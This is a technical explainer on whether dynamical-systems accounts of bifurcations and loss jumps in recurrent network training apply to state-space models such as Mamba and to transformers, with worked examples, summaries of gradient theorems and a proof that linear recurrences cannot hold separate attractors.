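# Whether bifurcation accounts of recurrent network training apply to state-space models and transformers

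## Recurrent networks, state-space models, transformers and bifurcations

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each element to the next. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the targets. On tasks that need memory, the loss often stays almost flat for a long time and then drops within a few steps. One explanation, from dynamical systems theory, is that the behaviour of the hidden state can change abruptly while the weights change smoothly. At some critical setting of the weights, the network gains a stable state in which it can keep a piece of information, and the loss changes with it. Mathematicians call this kind of qualitative change a bifurcation. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps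 in RNN training*, credit the idea to Doya, who showed in the early 1990s that even a network with a single unit can pass through a bifurcation as training changes one of its parameters.

The bifurcation account was developed for networks whose state passes through a nonlinear function at every step. Most large language models work differently. Transformers use the whole sequence so far at each position, and state-space models (SSMs) such as Mamba update a hidden state linearly. Some models combine the two, including large hybrids from the Kimi, NVIDIA and Tencent Hunyuan teams cited in *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026). Whether the bifurcation account applies to any of these models depends first on what each one carries from one position to the next.

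### Three update rules

In the table, x(t) is the input at position t and h(t) the hidden state.

| Model | Rule | What holds the past |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear recurrent network | h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t)) | A vector of fixed size, which goes through f at every step |
| Linear recurrence | h(t+1) = A(x(t)) h(t) + b(x(t)) | A vector of fixed size, which the model only multiplies and adds to |
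| Causal attention | y(t) = Σ a(t,i) v(i), summed over i ≤ t | A list with one entry per position so far |

In the nonlinear network, W and U are weight matrices and f is a function such as tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1.

The linear rule follows the notation of *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024), where A is the transition matrix. In early SSMs this matrix was the same at every step. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) let the update depend on the current input and called the result a selective state-space model. Mamba's transition matrix is A(x) = exp(Δ(x)A), where A is here a diagonal matrix of learned numbers and Δ(x) is a positive step size that the layer computes from the input. By default the diagonal entries start at −1, −2, −3 and so on, so each component of the state is multiplied by a factor between 0 and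 1 at each step. The larger Δ is, the faster the state shrinks and the more of the memory is overwritten. With an entry of −1 and Δ = 0.01, the state keeps 99 per cent of its value per step and about 37 per cent after a hundred steps. With Δ = 5, a single step removes more than 99 per cent of it.

Gu and Dao show that in the simplest case, with one state component and A = −1, the recurrence becomes h(t) = (1 − g)h(t−1) + g x(t), where the gate g lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the input. Older gated recurrent networks have a similar formula, but their gates usually also depend on the previous hidden state, which makes the networks nonlinear in the state. Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, is simpler still. In Lahoti and colleagues' formulation, it multiplies the whole state by one number between 0 and 1. They also point out that Mamba's released code computes the input term b(x) with a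 cruder approximation than the one given in the paper. The transition factor is the same either way, so the discrepancy doesn't affect stability.

An SSM as a whole is still nonlinear. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, define it as a stack of linear recurrent layers with a nonlinearity after each. The nonlinearity acts only on a layer's output, so the state update from one position to the next within the layer is linear.

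Here, "state-space model" means only a model whose recurrent layers are linear in the state. Gu and Dao note that other fields use the term for almost any process with a hidden state. Neuroscientists, for instance, fit both linear and nonlinear state-space models to recordings. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026), the nonlinear version could represent a system with two stable states, which the linear version inherently could not.

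Attention has no counterpart to h. At each position the layer computes three vectors from the input: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight a(t,i) is large where the query at t resembles the key at i; in the standard version it equals exp(q(t)·k(i)/√d), with d the length of the key, divided by the sum of the same expression over all positions up to t. The output is the weighted average of the values. Tiezzi, Casoni and colleagues (2024), in *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing*, describe how the stored keys and values grow with every position, in contrast to the fixed-size state of a recurrent network. One could call that growing store a state. But each step appends an entry and leaves the earlier ones as they were, so no rule maps a space of fixed dimension back into itself, and the usual definitions of stability need exactly such a rule. (So-called linear attention replaces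 the exponential with a simpler product and can then run as a linear recurrence. It belongs in the table's second row.)

### Fixed points, attractors and bifurcations

With constant input and fixed weights, a recurrent network is a map F from each state to the next. A fixed point is a state h* with F(h*) = h*. The Jacobian at h*, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, approximates how small deviations from h* change at each step. If all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, small deviations die out and the fixed point is stable. If any eigenvalue has magnitude above 1, deviations grow in some direction. If the largest magnitude is exactly 1, the Jacobian does not settle whether a fixed point of a nonlinear map is stable. A linear map can then be marginally stable, meaning that deviations persist without growing.

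An attractor is a state, or set of states, to which nearby states return. The simplest kind is a stable fixed point, but a repeating cycle can also be an attractor. The states that end up at an attractor form its basin. A network is multistable if it has two or more attractors for the same weights and input. It can then remember an earlier input, because its present state depends on which basin that input put it in. Holding a discrete memory this way is called latching.

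A single recurrent unit can undergo a bifurcation. With no input, suppose its state follows h(t+1) = tanh(w h(t)). Zero is a fixed point for every w, and the slope of the map there is w. For w between 0 and 1, every starting value shrinks towards zero, so the information about where the unit started is lost. As w increases smoothly past 1, the number of attractors changes from one to two. Small values now grow until the flattening of tanh stops them, and the state settles at one of two new stable points, one on each side of zero. These points lie at about ±0.50 for w = 1.1 and ±0.86 for w = 1.5. The sign of the starting value persists indefinitely, so the unit stores one bit.

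This is a pitchfork bifurcation. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) lists it as one of five standard types that can occur at a fixed point of a discrete-time system when a single parameter μ varies. For each type, the full system reduces to a short formula near the critical value μ = 0.

| Type | Next state | What happens as μ rises through 0 |
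|---|---|---|
| Pitchfork | (1+μ)h − h³ | One stable point gives way to two |
| Saddle-node | h + μ − h² | A stable and an unstable point appear together |
| Transcritical | (1+μ)h − h² | Two fixed points exchange stability |
| Flip | −(1+μ)h + h³ | A stable point gives way to a stable alternation between two values |
| Neimark–Sacker | Rotation in a plane, with growth 1+μ and cubic damping | A stable point gives way to a stable loop |

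Without the squared and cubed terms, nothing would stop the growth once μ became positive, and none of the new attractors in the table would exist.

A recurrent network's attractors depend on its input. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) redraw Doya's example of a single unit with its recurrent weight fixed at 5 and an adjustable bias. The unit has two attractors over a middle range of the bias, and one of them disappears at either end of that range. An input enters the equation in the same place as the bias, so a strong enough pulse can push the state into the other basin, where it stays after the pulse ends. For a general input sequence, Pascanu and colleagues treat the input as part of the map, so a different map applies at each step. "The attractors of the network" therefore means the attractors under some chosen input, often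 a blank or constant one, and a study that reports them has to name that input.

### Four kinds of time

The word "dynamics" turns up all over machine learning, and it refers to at least four different processes.

| Kind of time | What one step changes |
|---|---|
| Sequence position | The hidden state, from one element of the input to the next |
| Layer depth | The representation of the sequence, from one layer to the next |
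| Generation | The text so far, which grows by the model's own latest output |
| Training | The weights |

The classical account involves two of these at once, because it describes how the dynamics along sequence position change during training. Training varies the weights, which play the part of w in the tanh example. At each point in training, the weights define a map on hidden states, and that map has some set of attractors. A bifurcation happens when an update moves the weights across a boundary where that set changes.

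A result about one kind of time, such as sequence position, does not transfer to another, such as depth, without further argument. An earlier proof shows that linear SSMs can simulate general recurrent networks, but Merrill and colleagues observe that it needs an unlimited number of layers. The proof uses depth in place of sequence position. A model with a few dozen layers, each with its own weights, ends long before any long-run behaviour along depth could emerge.

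When a model generates text, its output is fed back as input, so the feedback loop passes through every nonlinear part of the model. A Mamba model generating text is therefore a nonlinear feedback system, even though each of its recurrent layers is linear in its state. A transformer that got stuck repeating one phrase might reasonably count as having reached an attractor of this loop. But we can't tell from either example whether the model has attractors while it reads text supplied by someone else, which is the case the classical account describes.

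A sudden drop in the loss during training is weak evidence for a bifurcation in the hidden state, because gradient descent can produce a plateau followed by a drop without one. This can happen when the weights slowly leave a flat region or saddle point of the loss landscape.

### State tracking

Comparing architectures requires tasks that demand memory from all of them, and the usual choice is state tracking. Merrill and colleagues informally describe it as a task in which a text specifies a series of updates to the state of some world, and the goal is to determine the final state.

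The smallest example is parity, where the model reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs whether the number of ones is odd. Merrill and colleagues compare it to a light switch that each 1 flips and each 0 leaves alone. Permutation composition is harder. Suppose there are five cups, each holding a different ball, and a list of swaps. Swapping the contents of cups 1 and 3, then those of cups 3 and 5, moves the ball from cup 1 to cup 5. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to cup 3. The model has to track which of 120 possible arrangements the balls are in and apply the swaps in the right order, whereas the order of the bits doesn't affect parity.

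Formally, these are word problems, in which the task is to compute the product of a sequence of group elements. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trains transformers on permutations, with single permutations as the inputs and the product so far as the target at each position. Many experiments use A5, the group of 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Merrill and colleagues compare A5 with two other groups of 60 elements, so that size alone cannot account for any difference in difficulty. The choice of group matters because theory puts limits on which groups a transformer or a common SSM of fixed depth can handle at arbitrary length.

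A5 is a narrow model of what language demands. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) calls it a closed-world case, with a fixed set of slots and a deterministic answer, and contrasts it with a story in which a book changes hands and the reader comes to expect words about reading. This narrowness is mostly an advantage for studying attractors, because the experimenter knows exactly which discrete states the model has to keep separate.

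Parity also shows why the question is open, because a network can compute it with or without attractors. A nonlinear network can store the current parity in one of two attractors, with each 1 moving the state to the other. Lahoti and colleagues instead use a linear recurrence that rotates a two-dimensional state by half a turn at each 1 and leaves it unchanged at each 0, so the state always points in one of two opposite directions. Both solutions are correct in exact arithmetic. But if the state is slightly off, the attractor network pulls it back, while the rotation preserves the error.

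### Three claims to test

The bifurcation account bundles together three claims. A given architecture could satisfy one and fail the others.

**Attractors form during training.** According to this claim, an untrained network lacks the attractors its task requires, and learning creates them. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) reports a clear instance, in which bifurcations create a network's memories and later bifurcations destroy them. That network learned by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, so the result does not establish whether gradient descent does the same.

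The evidence is less clear for gradient descent. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, trained networks of 40 units to store two numbers from an input stream and output their sum at the end of the trial. In one representative run, accuracy stayed low until about epoch 120. The layout of slow points, the states where the network moves least, then reorganised within a few epochs, and accuracy rose abruptly. But a slow point need not be a fixed point. Nearby trajectories can converge towards it and still drift, which hardly matters over a short trial. In simplified networks that allow an exact analysis, Haputhanthri and colleagues found that such structures can emerge without a preceding bifurcation. Their task requires storing continuous quantities, and an approximate line of slow points is a natural way to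 do that. True attractors suit parity better, because the network must keep only two states apart, but over strings of any length.

**Their formation causes loss jumps.** Establishing this causal claim takes more than a bifurcation that coincides with a drop in loss. Hazelden and Shea-Brown propose a mechanism. Near a pitchfork-type bifurcation, the slope of the map approaches 1, disturbances decay slowly, and the effect of a tiny weight change accumulates over the sequence. The gradient becomes large and points mostly along one direction, so parts of the task aligned with that direction improve quickly while others stall or get worse. They show a pitchfork appearing at a sharp loss drop in a network that learns to imitate another network. Their derivation assumes an isolated bifurcation whose effect dominates the gradient, and how often ordinary training meets that condition is an empirical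 question.

*Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019), however, showed no connection between bifurcations and jumps in performance in its examples. Pascanu and colleagues had already argued that crossing a bifurcation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for gradients to explode. The attractor that appears or vanishes may lie in a part of the state space that the network never visits, and a small weight change can also move the state across an existing basin boundary without any bifurcation. The jumps do not always help, either. Eisenmann and colleagues treat them mainly as an obstacle to training, while Haputhanthri and colleagues study the moment at which a network acquires a skill, so a test of this claim has to record whether each jump improves or worsens performance.

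Bengio and colleagues argued in 1994 that a recurrent network which stores information robustly against noise must have vanishing gradients. Near an attractor, the Jacobian shrinks a disturbance at every step. Training multiplies the same Jacobians to link a late output to an early input, so the learning signal shrinks too. Pascanu and colleagues also argued that a vanished gradient between two distant positions suggests the network is converging to an attractor, because the later state no longer depends on small changes in the earlier one.

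Of the three claims, this one depends most directly on the update rule. In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian varies with the state, so it can shrink errors close to an attractor and magnify differences elsewhere. In a linear recurrence, the Jacobian is the transition matrix A(x), which is the same for every state. If its eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude, it erases noise and stored information at the same rate. If their magnitude is exactly 1, the recurrence can keep both its memory and its gradient, but it also keeps every error. Attention connects distant positions directly, without a chain of Jacobians along the sequence, so the trade-off has no obvious form in a transformer.

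## Theorems that link bifurcations to gradients in nonlinear recurrent networks

Gradient descent requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. In a recurrent network that derivative builds up along the sequence, because a small change in a weight alters every update and each altered state feeds into the next. For a single unit, let s(t) be the derivative of the state h(t) with respect to a weight. The chain rule gives

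s(t+1) = J(t) s(t) + d(t),

where J(t) is the slope of the update at the current state and d(t) is the direct effect of the weight on that one step. If the state settles at a stable fixed point, J and d become constants and s tends to d/(1 − J). This quotient grows without limit as the slope approaches 1, and it goes to zero if d does. Much of the theory extends one of these two facts to larger networks.

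### A target that training cannot reach

According to Eisenmann and colleagues, Doya also pointed out in 1992 that a bifurcation can make the training target unreachable, because the unit's behaviour changes discretely there. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series* (2019) describes such a case for the rule h(t+1) = tanh(w h(t) + b), where training adjusts w to bring the resting state to −0.25.

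Suppose the bias b is 0.1 and the target is −0.25. At w = 1.5 the unit has a stable point at about −0.80, and gradient descent lowers w, which raises that point. At w ≈ 1.30 the stable point has risen only to −0.48, where it meets an unstable point and both disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation. The state then moves to the remaining attractor at about 0.83, and the squared error jumps from about 0.05 to about 1.2. No value of w gives a stable point at the target, because only w ≈ 1.42 puts a fixed point there and that point is unstable.

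Just before the jump, the slope J at the stable point is close to 1, so d/(1 − J) is very large. One oversized update can then undo the progress of hundreds of earlier training steps.

Doya conjectured that crossing a bifurcation makes gradients explode. Pascanu and colleagues replaced this with a broader sufficient condition, crossing a boundary between basins of attraction. In Doya's example, this can happen at any bias between the two bifurcation values. They proposed gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size. Clipping limits the parameter update at a steep wall in the loss but does not change the loss itself.

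### The latching–gradient trade-off

In 1994, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi described a trade-off between keeping a memory despite noise and preserving gradients over many steps. Suppose that, in a region around an attractor, the Jacobian multiplies the size of every small disturbance by at most η < 1 per step. Noise of size δ at each step can then displace the state by at most δ + ηδ + η²δ + … = δ/(1 − η). If that is less than the distance to the edge of the region, the state never leaves and the memory is kept. But the same contraction limits the gradient across n steps to at most ηⁿ.

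The unit h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) has stable fixed points near ±0.96, where the map's slope is about 0.17. Near these points, noise of up to 0.01 per step moves the state by no more than about 0.012, and a gradient passed back through ten steps shrinks to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ of its original size.

A weaker latch only delays the loss of gradient. With a weight of 1.1, the slope at the stable points is 0.82, so about 14 per cent of the gradient survives ten steps and three parts in a billion survive a hundred. The same noise can also push the state about 0.056 away from a stable point, and the basin boundary at zero is much closer than before.

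Some gradient still reaches the starting state before the state settles near an attractor. If the unit with weight 2 starts at 0.01, the derivative of the current state with respect to the starting state rises to about 39 after six steps, because the slope near zero is 2. It falls to 0.28 by the tenth step and shrinks about sixfold with every step after that. Changing the weight can also still move the attractor. At the stable point near 0.96, the derivative of the state with respect to w is about 0.1 however long the sequence is. But the derivative with respect to the early input that determined which of the two attractors the state approached vanishes as the sequence gets longer.

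Pascanu and colleagues proved a related result that holds for every state. If the recurrent weight matrix is small enough, long-range gradients vanish. The threshold is 1/γ, where γ is the steepest slope of the activation function, so it is 1 for tanh and 4 for the sigmoid. They state the condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue, but their proof bounds the norm of the matrix, which for a general matrix means the largest singular value. Below the threshold, all starting states converge, so the network has no latch. Latches become possible above it, but the gradient still vanishes near each of them.

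### Dynamics that keep a learning signal

Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, asked which kinds of long-run behaviour avoid vanishing and exploding gradients. They worked in continuous time and classified dynamics by their Lyapunov exponents, which measure the exponential rate at which small disturbances grow or shrink. The gradient vanishes in directions with a negative exponent and explodes in those with a positive one, so the signal lasts only where the exponent is zero.

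At a point attractor, all the exponents are negative. A continuous attractor, such as a line or ring of resting states, has a zero exponent for each direction along it, so it can preserve both a continuous value and a gradient. However, almost any small change to the weights destroys it, and learning makes many such changes. Park and colleagues give the example of a network, dh/dt = tanh(Wh), whose recurrent weights all start at zero. Every state is a resting state until the first weight updates.

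A stable limit cycle, in which the state keeps moving round a loop, can preserve a learning signal. Disturbances off the loop die out, but a disturbance along it permanently changes the phase, which gives one zero Lyapunov exponent. A limit cycle also survives small weight changes. A network of n units can hold up to n/2 independent cycles, whose joint motion lies on a torus. Park and colleagues conjecture that these periodic and quasi-periodic dynamics are the only ones that in general keep a learning signal and are robust to weight changes.

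Oscillations are less convenient than point attractors for storing memories. A phase shift caused by noise persists just as one caused by a useful signal does. To read a stored phase shift, the network also needs a reference oscillator with exactly the same period, and keeping the two periods equal takes the same fine tuning that makes continuous attractors fragile.

The practical benefit may come mostly at the start of training. Park and colleagues initialised tanh networks and gated recurrent units with oscillating pairs of units. On a copying task and on images presented as sequences, only networks initialised this way learned reliably. On two other benchmarks, they learned faster and reached better solutions. Training often ended in solutions that no longer oscillated, which suggests that the dynamics that help a network learn a long dependency can differ from those it ends up using.

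### Bifurcations in piecewise-linear networks

Eisenmann and colleagues prove what happens to the gradient at particular bifurcations. Their network follows

h(t) = A h(t−1) + W max(h(t−1), 0) + C x(t) + b.

Here A is a diagonal matrix of fixed weights, unlike the input-dependent transition matrix of a selective SSM. The maximum acts on each unit separately, so which units are above zero determines which linear rule the network follows. A network of M units therefore has 2^M regions, each with its own rule, and it changes rule when a unit crosses zero. The borders between regions allow bifurcations that smooth networks do not have.

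| Bifurcation | What happens to the fixed point or cycle | Proved effect on the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate transcritical | It moves off to infinity as an eigenvalue tends to +1 | Diverges |
| Border-collision | It reaches a border and its behaviour changes, or it meets another fixed point or cycle there and both disappear | Vanishes |
| Degenerate flip | An eigenvalue reaches −1, with infinitely many two-step cycles nearby | Vanishes, if it is a fixed point |
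| Center | A complex pair of eigenvalues reaches the unit circle, and nearby states circle without approaching | No theorem |

The proof of divergence generalises the quotient d/(1 − J). With many units, the denominator becomes the determinant of I − J, where I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian at the fixed point (or the product of Jacobians around a cycle). This determinant goes to zero when an eigenvalue of J reaches 1. For one unit with slope a and bias 1, the fixed point is 1/(1 − a) and its derivative with respect to a is 1/(1 − a)². Raising a from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the fixed point from 10 to 100 and the derivative from 100 to 10,000. The theorem covers every starting state in the basin, because all of them eventually follow the linear rule that holds at the attractor. The derivative becomes infinite only in the limit of unlimited sequence length. If the same unit starts at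 zero with a = 1, its derivative after 100 steps is 4,950.

At a border collision, one unit's state is exactly zero. The weights that carry its output then multiply zero and have no direct effect on the next step, so d = 0. Eisenmann and colleagues state the theorem for the whole gradient, but this argument covers only the weights leaving the unit at the border, so we can safely conclude only that some components of the gradient vanish. For example, suppose a network has one unit, with slope 0.5 below zero and −1.5 above it. As the bias b rises through zero, a stable fixed point at 2b reaches the border and gives way to a stable alternation between two values. As b approaches zero from below, the derivative of the fixed point with respect to the lower slope is 4b, which goes to zero, but its derivative with respect to the bias remains 2.

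The flip result follows from the border-collision theorem because, when a fixed point undergoes a degenerate flip, a two-step cycle collides with a border at the same parameter values.

A vanishing gradient alone does not make the loss jump. Eisenmann and colleagues explain that a stable fixed point or cycle can lose stability at a border collision. Gradients explode immediately after that, and the loss has a steep slope next to the flat spot where the gradient vanished.

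### Finding the bifurcations during training

Eisenmann and colleagues wrote a search algorithm, SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed Points), to look for these events in trained networks. It guesses which units are above zero at each point of a possible cycle. The guess makes the equations linear, so the algorithm can solve them exactly and check whether the signs of the solution match the guess. If they match, the network has that cycle; otherwise, the algorithm uses the solution's signs as the next guess.

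Exhaustive search is practical only for small cases, since a five-step cycle in a ten-unit network has about 2^50 combinations of regions. In two-unit networks, the number of combinations that SCYFI tried grew roughly in proportion to cycle length. For fixed points in larger networks with realistic weights, it grew at most polynomially with the number of units. This speed isn't guaranteed in general, so a run that finds no further attractor doesn't prove that none exists. Bifurcations can be detected by comparing the fixed points and cycles found at neighbouring weight settings.

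In the simplest demonstration, the network learned to reproduce a 16-step cycle with only two trainable parameters, so the whole loss landscape could be plotted. The bifurcation curves lay along the cliffs in this landscape, and in both training runs shown, the loss jumped as the weights crossed a curve.

A more realistic network, with 6 state variables, 20 hidden units, 272 parameters and 2^20 (about a million) linear regions, learned the membrane voltage of a rodent cortical neuron. Its loss jumped steeply several times during training. Eisenmann and colleagues show one of these jumps in detail. The network was already producing a voltage trace close to the recording when a degenerate transcritical bifurcation sent its state towards minus infinity, and the learned behaviour was lost. Another network, with 9 state variables and 124 parameters, was trained on a simulated neuron. Its loss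 jumped at a border-collision bifurcation that replaced a fixed point with a cycle. In a five-unit network learning a two-step cycle, the loss jumped at a degenerate flip bifurcation.

These cases establish that the theorems describe events in actual training runs. They don't show how often loss jumps have this cause, because Eisenmann and colleagues present selected examples and no count over many runs. The networks were also learning to reproduce time series. None of them had to latch an input and report it later, so the experiments bear on the link between bifurcations and loss more than on the formation of memories. (Experiments that look for bifurcations at loss jumps on memory tasks come later.)

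### Why teacher forcing can avoid a bifurcation

Doya suggested avoiding the problem either by starting the network with the right kind of dynamics or by using teacher forcing, which replaces the network's state during training with a state taken from the data. Generalized teacher forcing uses a weighted average of the two states, with weight 1 − α on the network's own state and α on the state inferred from the data. This multiplies each Jacobian in the chain-rule product by 1 − α.

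Eisenmann and colleagues prove that a large enough mixing weight α rules out the degenerate transcritical bifurcation. Let r be the sum of the norms of A and W. If r is at most 1, any α between 0 and 1 is enough. Otherwise α must exceed 1 − 1/r, which is 0.5 for r = 2. The product of Jacobians then has norm below 1, so none of its eigenvalues can equal 1. In a demonstration with a ten-unit network, α = 0.1 gave a smooth loss curve, while a run with gradient clipping alone had several sharp jumps. At that α the theorem covers only networks with r below about 1.11, so it may not fully explain the smooth curve.

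The proof concerns the network with the data mixed in, but the network can still have an eigenvalue of 1 when it runs freely with the same weights. The method also needs a target for the hidden state at each step. A time series can supply one, but the answer to a parity problem doesn't determine what the hidden state should be.

### One dominant direction near a bifurcation

Hazelden and Shea-Brown study the direction of the gradient near a bifurcation for finite sequences. Their analysis centers on the parameter-to-state Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every hidden-state entry, across all sampled trajectories and time steps, with respect to every weight. The gradient of the loss is the transpose of this matrix times the derivative of the loss with respect to the states, so an error in the states can change the weights only through the Jacobian.

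Near a fixed point that is about to bifurcate, classical theory separates one slow motion from everything else. A single number μ measures how far the weights are from the bifurcation, and the slow motion α(t) runs along one direction v in state space. If α is far more sensitive to μ than the rest of the state is to anything, the Jacobian is approximately

(dα/dμ ⊗ v) · dμ/dθ,

where θ stands for all the weights and ⊗ combines the time course of α with the direction v. A weight change shifts μ, the shift alters α at each step, and α moves the state along v. The matrix has rank one. Whatever the errors are, the gradient can only point towards or away from the bifurcation. For a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, where a rotation is involved, there are two directions instead of one.

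The size of dα/dμ depends on the sequence length T. Without the squared and cubed terms, α(t) = (1 + μ)^t α(0), and its derivative at μ = 0 is t α(0). The squares of these derivatives over T steps sum to a value proportional to T³, so the overall size, the square root of that sum, grows as T^(3/2). A sequence ten times as long gives a sensitivity about 32 times as large. In the full pitchfork at μ = 0, the cubic term draws the state towards zero, and the derivative eventually grows only as the square root of t. The T^(3/2) rate therefore applies while the state is small enough for the dynamics to be nearly linear, and linear recurrences can show the same growth.

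To test the reduction, Hazelden and Shea-Brown built tanh networks of 32 units around each of the five standard bifurcations. They mixed the critical direction densely with random stable dynamics, so that no single unit carried it, and differentiated with respect to all 1,056 weights and biases. Each trajectory ran for 1,024 steps, of which they kept the last six. The effective rank measures how many directions the matrix really uses. At the closest distance to the bifurcation, averages over five random seeds were:

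| Bifurcation | Effective rank | Error of the predicted Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| Pitchfork | 1.04 | 0.7% |
| Transcritical | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| Saddle-node | 1.01 | 3.3% |
| Flip | 1.07 | 8.4% |
| Neimark–Sacker | 2.08 | 7.5% |

The effective rank is that of the Jacobian multiplied by its own transpose. The agreement is good, and the predictions were not fitted to the measured matrix. But the networks were designed to contain one isolated bifurcation, and Hazelden and Shea-Brown don't claim that random networks behave this cleanly.

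They then trained a network on two tasks at once. It had to reach two different fixed points from two groups of starting states and settle into an orbit from a third group. The theory predicts interference between the tasks. If a_m measures how strongly task m's error aligns with the dominant direction, and a is the sum over tasks, the loss of task m changes at a rate proportional to −a_m a, so a task gets worse when its alignment has the opposite sign to the total. As predicted, when the network acquired the fixed points near step 8,800, their loss dropped abruptly while the orbit loss rose, and the orbit loss then stayed high for much longer. The formula gave the right sign for most of the main changes, with a few large misses where other directions mattered too.

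The same formula helps to reconcile drops in the loss with upward jumps. Summed over tasks, the rate is proportional to −a², so the total loss cannot rise if the weights move in infinitesimal steps. A catastrophic jump like the one in the neuron model requires a finite step that overshoots. Consistent with this, an optimiser that rescaled the three most sensitive directions removed the large loss excursions in the joint task, but rescaling only one did not. Hazelden and Shea-Brown did not match the three directions to particular bifurcations and treat the result as supporting evidence.

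Their last experiment used a network already trained on 15 tasks from neuroscience. They kept the weights fixed and gradually changed an input signal from its response-period value to its memory-period value. For one memory task, they also traced the fixed points. A single stable point gave way to a ring-like family of marginally stable ones over the same range of input values where sensitivity peaked. This is useful evidence that the measure can locate a change in dynamics, but the input caused the change, so the experiment does not show a bifurcation during learning.

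### Assumptions behind the proofs

Separate attractors require nonlinear feedback, but large gradients depend on it much less. Within one region, the piecewise-linear network follows a linear rule, which cannot have two isolated fixed points. The network becomes multistable only because the rule changes when the state crosses a border. But the derivative 1/(1 − a)² came from a single linear region, and the T^(3/2) rate came from a formula without its nonlinear terms. A gradient that grows sharply as an eigenvalue approaches 1 is therefore poor evidence that an attractor has formed.

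The reduction to one direction also assumes an isolated bifurcation. Hazelden and Shea-Brown bound the error by a term that shrinks near the bifurcation plus terms that shrink as the critical sensitivity outgrows the others. The critical sensitivity may not outgrow the others if two bifurcations are close together, if the critical direction is strongly coupled to the rest of the network, or if the input drives the transition.

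The theorems also require trajectories to come near the fixed point or cycle that changes at the bifurcation. Eisenmann and colleagues assume that a trajectory starts in the basin of attraction of that point or cycle, and they take the limit of long times. Hazelden and Shea-Brown need the sampled states to lie close to the fixed point. A short task may end before the trajectory gets close enough for either result to apply.

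These theorems all assume a bifurcation and derive a property of the gradient. None proves that training will reach a bifurcation, or that a given loss jump came from one. Hazelden and Shea-Brown warn that a change in a slow manifold (a set of states along which the network drifts slowly) can produce the same peak in sensitivity and collapse in rank as a bifurcation. Telling the two causes apart requires finding the network's fixed points and cycles before and after the jump.

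## What attractors and bifurcations can mean when the recurrence is linear in its state

A recurrence that is linear in its state cannot have two separate attractors under the same input. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and also shows what such a model can use as memory instead of multiple attractors.

### The gap between two trajectories

Take the rule h(t+1) = A(x(t)) h(t) + b(x(t)) and run it twice on the same inputs from two different starting states. Let e(t) be the gap between the two runs. Subtracting one update from the other cancels b and leaves

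e(t+1) = A(x(t)) e(t).

After T steps the gap is e(T) = P(T) e(0), where P(T) is the product of the transition matrices A(x(T−1)) ⋯ A(x(0)). This product depends on the inputs but not on either state.

This gap holds all of the layer's memory. Suppose two texts differ only in their opening words. After those words, both runs receive the same inputs, so whatever remains of the gap is all the layer retains about the opening.

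Suppose some trajectory is an attractor, so that every run starting within a small distance r of it converges to it. Then P(T) e tends to zero for every initial displacement e shorter than r. Multiplying e by a constant multiplies P(T) e by the same constant, so P(T) e tends to zero for longer displacements too. Every run, wherever it starts, therefore converges to the same trajectory, and there cannot be a second attractor. If instead P(T) v does not tend to zero for some direction v, a run displaced even slightly along v does not converge back to the original trajectory, so no single trajectory attracts all its neighbours.

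If a linear rule with constant input has two fixed points, every point on the straight line through them is also a fixed point. For example, a layer with two components might multiply one by 1 and the other by 0.5. States then return to a line, but errors along the line persist. One can call the line a continuous attractor, but it doesn't consist of separate memories with basins around them. A linear recurrence can hold information indefinitely without its state growing without bound only if it is marginally stable.

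P(T) is also the Jacobian that carries the gradient from step T back to the start. A linear recurrence therefore preserves the difference between two histories exactly as well as it preserves the gradient, whereas a nonlinear latch can keep two histories distinct even as its gradient vanishes.

### Stacked layers, generation and rounding

A whole model has nonlinear functions between its recurrent layers, so it needs a further argument. While the model reads a given text, higher layers do not feed back into lower ones, so the first recurrent layer receives only the text. If that layer contracts, its two runs converge, and so do the outputs it passes up. The gap in the second layer then follows the same equation as before, plus a term caused by the difference between its inputs, which fades. If the second layer also contracts at a steady rate and its state stays bounded, its gap fades too,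 and the same reasoning applies to every layer above. Nonlinear functions between contracting layers therefore do not give the stack a second attractor.

However, a marginally stable first layer can make a higher layer look like a latch. Suppose the first layer holds h₁ at 0.3 or −0.3, and the second follows h₂(t+1) = 0.5 h₂(t) + tanh(10 h₁(t)). The second layer then rests at about 1.99 or −1.99 and recovers from any disturbance to h₂. An experimenter who disturbed only this layer would conclude that it had two attractors. But the memory is in h₁, where nothing corrects an error. If h₁ drifts from 0.3 to 0.2, h₂ only falls to about 1.93, but if h₁ drifts across zero, h₂ changes sign and the memory is reversed.

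The argument fails when the model generates text, because two runs can then receive different inputs and b no longer cancels.

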